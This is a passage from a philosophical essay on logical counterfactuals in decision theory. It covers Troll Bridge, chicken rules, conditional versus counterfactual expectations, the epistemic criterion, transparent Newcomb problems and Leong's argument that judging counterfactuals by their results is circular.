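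A subtler problem is that an action taken at random may not have the same results as the same action taken deliberately. Suppose the predictor in the original Newcomb's problem can foresee the agent's deliberate choices but not its random ones. An agent that deliberately takes one box finds B full, and on the rare occasions when it takes both at random, it gets $1,001,000. Taking both boxes therefore looks better to it than taking one, so it switches. From then on the predictor leaves B empty, and the agent gets $1,000 when it takes both boxes and nothing when it takes one at random, so it has no reason to switch back. Its conditional expectations all match what it has seen, but it ends up with $1,000, as a CDT agent would.

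### Troll Bridge

*Troll Bridge*, Demski's presentation of results by Eisenstat, describes a failure that exploration doesn't fix. An agent wants to cross a bridge. Crossing safely is worth 10, and wading through the stream instead is worth 0. If the agent crosses for a dumb reason, a troll will blow up the bridge, and the agent will get −10.

The agent decides by conditional expectation and assigns probability 1 to whatever PA proves and 0 to whatever it refutes. To keep its conditional probabilities defined, it follows a chicken rule: if it ever gives crossing probability 0, it crosses, and if it gives staying probability 0, it stays. Otherwise it takes the option with the higher expected value, and it stays if the two are equal. The troll counts crossing because of the chicken rule as dumb:

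```
A():  if P(cross) = 0, cross
      if P(stay) = 0, stay
      if E( U | cross ) > E( U | stay ), cross
      otherwise, stay

U():  if A() = cross because P(cross) = 0, return -10
      if A() = cross for the other reason,  return 10
      otherwise,                             return 0
```

It seems the agent should cross. If it gives probability q to being the kind of reasoner that crosses by the chicken rule, crossing is worth 10(1 − q) − 10q = 10 − 20q, which is 9.8 when q is 1%. But the agent stays, for the following reason.

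1. Suppose that PA proves "if the agent crosses, U is −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses. By its code, either crossing had the higher expected value or P(cross) was 0.
3. Given the proof in step 1, the expected value of crossing is −10 unless P(cross) is 0. Staying is worth 0. So the agent didn't cross because of the expected value, and P(cross) must have been 0.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and U is −10.
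5. So if PA proves that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. PA can carry out steps 1 to 4 itself.
6. By Löb's theorem, PA proves that crossing leads to −10.

The agent is now certain that the bridge would explode, so the size of the loss doesn't matter. It would give up a likely gain of 10 to avoid losing even 0.000001.

In the five-and-ten problem, a chicken rule defends well against spurious proofs, because the agent can't prove it won't take an action without then taking it. In Troll Bridge, however, the rule gives the agent the dumb reason for crossing that the proof needs. Dropping the rule would bring back the spurious proofs, which arise much more often. Replacing it with random exploration doesn't help either, because the troll can blow up the bridge whenever the agent crosses at random, and a similar proof works.

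A troll that punishes exploration can also hurt some learning programs that never reason about proofs, depending on where they start. Suppose a program explores on 2% of rounds, tossing a coin on those rounds to decide whether to cross. If it otherwise crosses, it gets 10 on 98% of rounds and −10 on 1%, so its average from crossing is about 9.8 and it keeps crossing. If it otherwise stays, all its crossings are exploratory, so its average from crossing is −10 and it keeps staying. The agent that respects proofs, by contrast, refuses to cross whatever its initial beliefs. Demski says that a logical inductor that explores could cross safely for a long time, then find the proof and stop. He leaves out the proof of that case, which needs care because Step 3 assumes that the agent knows of any proof that exists, whereas a real agent knows only the proofs it has found. Critch's version of Löb's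 theorem for limited searches is the natural way to fill this gap.

One reader defended the reasoning by arguing that an agent that acts only on proofs could cross only by proving that crossing is safe, which would mean proving its own consistency, and only an inconsistent reasoner can do that. Demski agrees that staying put is understandable for such an agent, since it can't weigh risks. He objects to the agent with probabilities, which could weigh them but doesn't. He compares it to a chess player who rejects a move because only a bad player would make it, and a bad player would then lose the game. She should work out where the move leads before deciding whether it is bad. The agent in the cosmic-ray example makes the same mistake.

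### Any prior that respects proofs

In an online discussion, Eisenstat described conditioning as EDT with a prior over logic, meaning a set of initial probabilities for logical statements. A proof-based agent is then a special case, which recommends an action exactly when every reasonable prior would lead to the same one. He drew the more general conclusion that wherever a proof-based agent gets a counterfactual wrong, an agent that conditions gets it wrong too, whatever reasonable prior it starts from.

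In the consistency example, PA proves that if A() = 1, then U() = 0, although it seems that action 1 would have paid 10. PA can't refute "A() = 1", and the probability a logical inductor assigns to such a statement never shrinks to 0. The conditional probability given action 1 therefore stays well defined, and the probability of a payment of 0 given action 1 goes to 1, so the inductor ends up as certain of the wrong answer as the proof-searcher.

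Ordering by proof length recovered the right answer once we added the axiom that PA is consistent. With conditional probabilities, the same axiom makes matters worse. PA proves that if A returns 1, then PA is inconsistent, so adding the axiom gives "A() = 1" probability 0. Probabilities conditional on "A() = 1" are then undefined, and the agent gets no answer instead of a wrong one.

Eisenstat's argument applies only once the inductor has taken the proof into account. Before then, the inductor's estimate may well be closer to 10, since it may have learned U's payment rule but not yet the proof that uses Gödel's theorem. But this defense makes the quality of the agent's conditionals depend on when it stops thinking, and every improvement in its logic could make its decision worse.

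### Keeping the two expectations equal only in practice

Demski accepts both the betting argument and the lesson of Troll Bridge, and thinks they are compatible. He proposes that an agent's counterfactual expectations should match its conditional ones in every situation that actually arises, but that the agent shouldn't calculate one from the other. The two may then differ inside a hypothetical.

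This would break the proof at step 3. Suppose the agent decides by counterfactual expectations, which value crossing at 10. Inside the hypothetical where PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the conditional expectation falls to −10, but the counterfactual one can stay at 10. The agent may then cross because it expects a good outcome, in which case the troll leaves the bridge alone. Step 5 no longer follows, so Löb's theorem doesn't apply and the bad proof never appears. Outside the hypothetical, both expectations stay at 10, so the bookie has nothing to exploit.

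The troll could instead blow up the bridge whenever the two expectations differ. Demski replies that this troll would punish every agent that doesn't decide by conditional expectation, and agents that do decide that way don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so refusing would no longer be a mistake.

Demski has no set of rules that makes the two expectations agree in practice. If the rules are too weak, the agent can keep believing that it would have got $11 from taking both boxes. If they are too strong, proofs will fix the counterfactual expectations as well, and the agent will refuse to cross. He suggests a new kind of conditional bet as one way to avoid both problems. In an ordinary logical inductor, a trader bets on U given "cross" by combining bets on "cross" and on "cross and U = 10". Once PA proves that crossing leads to −10, the second bet is worthless, whatever happened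 on earlier crossings. The new bet would be a single contract that the market refunds if the agent stays, and experience of safe crossings could support its price despite such a proof. This means rejecting the usual definition of conditional probability as a fraction, even where the denominator isn't 0. Demski hadn't constructed such a market, and he expected that its agent would still need a chicken rule.

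One could also let proofs constrain the agent's probabilities less in general, which can happen to block the Troll Bridge argument. Demski finds this unprincipled because the agent would then miss easy profits elsewhere, and correcting that flaw would make it refuse to cross the bridge again.

More recent work applies probabilistic reasoning to the related problem of whether an agent would keep its own way of deciding if it could change it. Löb's theorem causes serious trouble for agents that demand proof that their successors will act well. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic positive results for agents that maximise expected value, under several versions of updateless decision theory. But an agent might endorse its own method and still be wrong about the bridge, since an agent that is certain the bridge would explode has no reason to wish it had crossed.

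## Whether there is a fact about what would follow

People who argue about Troll Bridge agree on the mathematics. PA proves that if the agent crosses, U is −10, and the agent does not cross. They disagree about what would have happened if it had crossed. Another proof can't settle that, because Demski accepts the proof and still thinks the agent made a mistake. If one side is right, some fact must make it right, perhaps a mathematical fact that holds for every reasoner or a fact about what this agent knows. Or there may be no such fact, and the conditional is a tool that works well or badly, in which case people disagree about what counts as working well.

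### An order among mathematical facts

If mathematical facts determine what would follow, some of them have to come before others, roughly as causes come before effects. An agent that supposed a different output could then keep the earlier facts and recalculate the later ones. Dependence graphs require such an order, and the accounts based on proof length were attempts to define one.

Eisenstat thought it absurd that there should be a fact about whether 417 × 596 = 248,532 comes before or after 251 × 622 = 156,122. He admitted that this was partly a feeling of arbitrariness, since we would have no way to find out which came first. That alone proves little, because mathematics may contain many facts that nobody can find out. His other reason was that the available tools, such as proof length, are unsuited to ordering such statements, because it is so easy to make up hard statements like the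 one he used against the revived conjecture.

A defender can reply that the order needn't cover every pair. Causal graphs leave most events unordered, such as a sneeze in Oslo and a storm in Peru, and this isn't considered a flaw. Perhaps the two products are unrelated in the same way. But whether they are unrelated depends on what we change to get a different product. Long multiplication uses 1 × 6 for both products but 7 × 6 only for the first. If 417 × 596 were different because 7 × 6 was 43, the other product would stay the same, but if it were different because 1 × 6 was 7, both would change. Another method of multiplication would give other links, so the links seem to depend on the method of calculation. A mathematical account would have to explain why one method is privileged.

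A definition could still settle the matter. It would take the text of the agent and its environment, return a payoff for each action, and get the agreed cases right without being told the answers:

- In the five-and-ten problem, taking the ten would pay 10.
- In the consistency example, action 1 would have paid 10.
- In Eisenstat's example with the remote digit of π, the untaken action would pay 10 or 0 according to what the digit really is.

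Defenders of FDT would add that a predictor who searches for a proof would fill box B if the agent took one box and leave it empty otherwise. This is hard to reconcile with the case of the digit, where the agent's choice must not seem to control an unrelated piece of arithmetic. A graph drawn by hand doesn't qualify as an account of these counterfactuals, because whoever drew it already knew the answers. Garrabrant's conjecture did qualify, at least in spirit, and so did the version in *Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited*. Both failed on cases from this list, but they were precise enough to be tested, and some other accounts are not.

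### What the agent doesn't yet know

Another proposal, the epistemic criterion, counts a counterfactual about mathematics as valid for an agent exactly when the "if" part is consistent with what the agent explicitly knows. An agent explicitly knows a fact if it already has the answer or could get it with negligible effort.

Someone who has never tried to factorise 3871 can suppose that it is prime and infer that 11,613, which is 3 × 3871, has exactly four divisors. She marks both claims as hypothetical to keep them separate from what she knows. If she later finds that 3871 is 7 × 7 × 79, she discards the hypothesis and whatever depended on it alone, and the rest of her knowledge is unchanged. Supposing that 2 + 2 is 5 would affect far more of her reasoning, because she could rewrite any sum to include 2 + 2. The criterion rules out that supposition because she knows it is false.

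This suits a deliberating program, which doesn't know its own output until it finishes and so may suppose each possible output in turn. Once it has decided, the other suppositions become invalid, but it no longer needs them.

The criterion determines which suppositions an agent may make, but the agent also needs to know what follows from them. Consider a five-and-ten agent that has found the spurious proof but hasn't yet worked out its output. It may still suppose that A() = 10, and it now knows both "if A() = 10, then U() = 0" and U's payout rule. If it combines the two, it learns in a line or two that A() isn't 10, so it can no longer suppose that it is. If it doesn't, it has two conflicting answers about U() and no reason to prefer either. More computing power doesn't help, because a faster agent can easily work out more answers, which leaves it with fewer suppositions.

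Eisenstat objects that an agent sometimes has to suppose things it already knows to be false. His main example is Newcomb's problem with both boxes transparent. Fiona can see that B is full, but she leaves the $1,000 because B would probably be empty if her function's output were "two boxes". Eisenstat looked for ways around this, such as saying that the agent went wrong by not staying ignorant of certain facts, but each failed on some other thought experiment. Chris_Leong similarly proposes that the agent set aside what it sees, which leaves open which facts to set aside. If agents may suppose known falsehoods, their conditionals depend on more than the probabilities they assign, and Eisenstat found it odd to call such conditionals epistemic. He thought that going further would require a richer idea of what an agent is.

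The same problem arises in a purely mathematical case. Suppose a reliable predictor calculates a remote digit of π. If the digit is odd, she asks the agent for $100. If it is even, she gives the agent $10,000, provided she predicts that it would have paid if asked. Before the agent knows the digit, a policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. An agent that updates on learning that the digit is odd then refuses to pay, abandoning the policy it would have chosen earlier. To keep to the policy, it must keep giving weight to the digit being even, which arithmetic rules out.

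Eisenstat conceded that a causal graph over logical statements fails here if the agent updates it in the usual way. The agent could instead choose a whole policy using its initial probabilities, and treat each theorem it learns as an observation. But if those probabilities respect all of logic, the true digit had probability 1 from the beginning, so the agent still won't pay. No computer can calculate such probabilities either. The approach might still work with initial probabilities that don't already contain all of mathematics, but it isn't clear which ones to use.

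One could also deny that these cases matter. Kocurek reports the ordinary judgement that someone who sees both boxes full should take both, since she would otherwise leave money behind, and EDT and CDT imply the same. Someone who accepts that judgement can keep the epistemic criterion but can't also defend FDT.

Two agents with the same beliefs but different accepted answers would refute the epistemic view. The smoking lesion case comes close, since its probabilities match those of Newcomb's problem, yet FDT's defenders say Fiona should smoke and should also take one box. A defender of the epistemic view can reply that Fiona has further beliefs about how lesions and predictors work. To establish the view, the defender would have to state a rule that derives the accepted answers from those further beliefs, written as ordinary probabilities.

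### What deliberation needs

Perhaps the conditional has no content beyond its use. On this view, "if A() were 10, U would pay 10" is right because an agent that relies on it deliberates well. Determinism needn't make the conditional useless for deliberation. *Determinism, Counterfactuals, and Decision* (Sandgren and Williamson 2020) argues that cases in which agents take determinism seriously do not undermine the counterfactual model of deliberation. (This is not the Williamson who defends the vacuity thesis.) The argument helps more with a human agent than with a program, because the options a program doesn't take conflict with arithmetic as well as with the past and the laws of nature.

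Philosophers of causation face a similar issue. Fernandes, in *Deliberative Approach to Causation*, argues that they can't simply stipulate which relation matters for control. They could have picked out many relations, so they must show by independent means why theirs is the right one. Subjunctive dependence hasn't yet met this requirement. The case for it rests on verdicts about examples and on the money FDT agents make, and critics dispute both.

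Counterfactuals may also have uses besides deliberation. Fernandes, in *The Branchpoint Proposal and the Role of Counterfactuals*, separates the counterfactuals we use for control from those we use to reason about evidence, and attributes trouble in Lewis's account to its use of one relation for both. The distinction is easy to apply to the consistency example, where action 1 would be evidence of a payment of 0, but A could have got 10 by taking it. It is harder to apply to Newcomb's problem, because two-boxers say that the choice is only evidence about the prediction, while defenders of FDT want to count the link as a kind of control.

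Chris Leong offered a prize for essays on this subject in *$1000 USD Prize Circular Dependency of Counterfactuals*, and a participant in the discussion gave a more deflationary account. The participant suggested that brains build a model of the world and that counterfactual reasoning is a class of operations on that model. There are many such operations, just as there are many ways of making a fist, and people learn which to use and when. If someone chooses badly in Newcomb's problem, the explanation is probably a long story about that person's life and how they heard the problem. We would explain an image classifier's mistaking a dog for a cat in a similar way, without expecting a perfect classifier to exist. To get an AI that did well on Newcomb's problem, the participant would build the AI first and then give it essays about the problem to read.

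Kocurek's suggestion that artificial agents learn which orderings and graphs earn the most is a more practical version of this view, and it doesn't require that a universal ordering exist. But the learner needs a score, and the participant's AI needs someone to decide which essays are right.

### Intuition, money and bets

Eisenstat's first counterexample relies on intuition to judge what would follow from an action. *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals* says only that a payment of 0 is not "really" a consequence of action 1, in an informal sense. Eisenstat anticipates the objection that the case is too strange for our intuitions to be reliable. He answers that the proof shows where the reasoning goes wrong, in the step from the action back to its cause.

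The same standard counts against FDT when Fiona leaves $1,000 that she can see. A defender who trusts intuition about Eisenstat's example but not about the boxes needs a reason for the difference. Eisenstat can support the first intuition by identifying a faulty step in a proof, but the critics also have support for theirs, because Fiona can see the million dollars. Leong adds that experts tend to discard intuitions that don't fit their theories, so the judgements of ordinary people may be better data. A survey like the one of the 86 biologists could collect those judgements about the boxes, though few people would understand Eisenstat's consistency example well enough to have an opinion.

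Money seems more objective. Suppose we run 10,000 copies of each of two programs through the problem with transparent boxes. One program leaves the $1,000 when it sees both boxes full, and the other takes everything. Both take the $1,000 when B is empty. The predictor, who is right 99% of the time, fills B for the copies she expects to leave the $1,000.

| Program | Copies that see a full box B | Average payoff of those copies | Average payoff of all 10,000 |
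|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the $1,000 | 9,900 | $1,000,000 | $990,010 |
| Takes both boxes | 100 | $1,001,000 | $11,000 |

Nobody disputes these numbers. FDT's claim to outperform its rivals relies on the last column. A causal decision theorist replies with the column before it, since among agents who found the same money, those who took both boxes got more. A trainer also has to choose between these comparisons. Rewarding programs by the last column teaches them to rank options with the prediction varying with the choice, while comparing only the copies that saw a full box teaches them to rank options with the money held fixed.

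Demski argues that counterfactual expectations should match conditional ones because an agent whose expectations differ can be led to accept losing bets. Applying this standard requires no intuitions or choice of comparison group, since the agent in his argument loses the same $3 whichever action it takes. But the standard does not constrain what an agent believes about actions it is certain not to take. It can also conflict with intuition, since the agent that refuses to cross Troll Bridge has matching expectations and no bookie can exploit it.

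### Leong's circle

In *The Nature of Counterfactuals*, Leong argues that judging counterfactuals by results is circular. He asks why agents don't construct crazy counterfactuals, such as one in which publishing a post makes the world explode, or one that fills in the future with random events. His answer is that we expect agents who use them to do badly, not that they are ugly. But to judge this, we have to imagine how agents with different counterfactuals would do, which requires a set of worlds that we count as possible.

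We can then ask why we chose that set. An agent might count only two worlds as possible, this one and one with unicorns and fountains of gold. We would again say that this agent does badly, relying on worlds that we count as possible and it does not. An agent that starts from a set W will therefore judge that agents who use W decide best, except in rare cases where the set makes no difference. Leong thinks Caspar Oesterheld made a very similar point when he suggested that there may be no neutral score for comparing CDT with EDT, because choosing the score may be as hard as choosing the theory.

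Leong accepts this circularity because he thinks a circular justification may not be so bad if the alternative is a chain of reasons that ends in something with no justification at all. He compares his position to Kant's view that the mind imposes space and time on experience, but he lets evidence revise the starting point, as relativity revised Kant's. He also regards counterfactuals as too basic to do without, since physicists imagine frictionless balls and mathematicians entertain propositions that may be false. But he finds it hard to say how this helps produce a concrete theory, and he has almost no idea how to handle circular justification in general.

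The circularity is less severe than Leong suggests, because a theory can fail by its own standard. A programmer who follows CDT might write an agent's code before the predictor examines it. Her code will affect the prediction, so for the original Newcomb's problem she writes an agent that takes one box. But an agent that follows CDT takes both boxes once it is in front of them. Requiring a theory to recommend itself therefore rules out some theories. It can't identify a single correct one, since the believer in unicorns may well recommend believing in unicorns.

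*Some thoughts on "The Nature of Counterfactuals"*, the essay that won Leong's prize, tries to ground counterfactuals in causation. It argues that people invented counterfactuals but not causation. Evolution produces many organisms with slightly different DNA, and the causal structure of the world determines which of them reproduce. In a causal universe, selecting agents for what they achieve favours agents that reason causally. We can state the historical fact that some organisms had more descendants than others without using a counterfactual. Leong agrees that evolution grounds our counterfactuals but says it is hard, arguably impossible, to talk about a heuristic "working well" without already using them.

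Evolution can try different DNA, and a trainer can run many programs and keep those that earn the most, but nobody can run the same function on the same input and get a different output. Selection therefore gives evidence about agents with other code, the case Kocurek's variable-function reading describes, but not about what would follow if this function returned something else.

Taylor made a related point about experiments in the discussion of the prize. A deterministic agent can drop two weights and find that the heavier one doesn't fall faster, but to apply the result to a drop it didn't make, it has to assume that the two occasions are alike. A program can take the five today and the ten tomorrow if its code distinguishes the days. To learn from this what the ten would have paid today, it has to know that U is the same on both days.

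Even the betting standard uses a small counterfactual. When we say that Demski's agent was wrong to accept the bets, we assume that refusing would have saved it $3 and changed nothing else. If the predictor filled box B only for agents that accept such bets, refusing would cost more than it saved. Everyone can agree to exclude predictors like that, so bets are a better standard than money for settling disputes between theories, though they settle fewer of them.

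To settle how to judge success, someone would need a reason for choosing a standard that doesn't come from one of the theories under test. Progress could also come from cases where the standards agree. If someone built the market that Demski hopes for, and its agent crossed Troll Bridge without bookies being able to exploit it, then bets and intuition would agree about that case. Both would still count against FDT in the case of the transparent boxes. If Fiona was at all unsure of her choice, a bookie who arrived after she had seen the million could profit from her low estimate of the payoff from taking both boxes. Only the average over everyone who enters favours leaving the $1,000. A defender of FDT has to explain why that average should matter to someone who already knows what is in her boxes.
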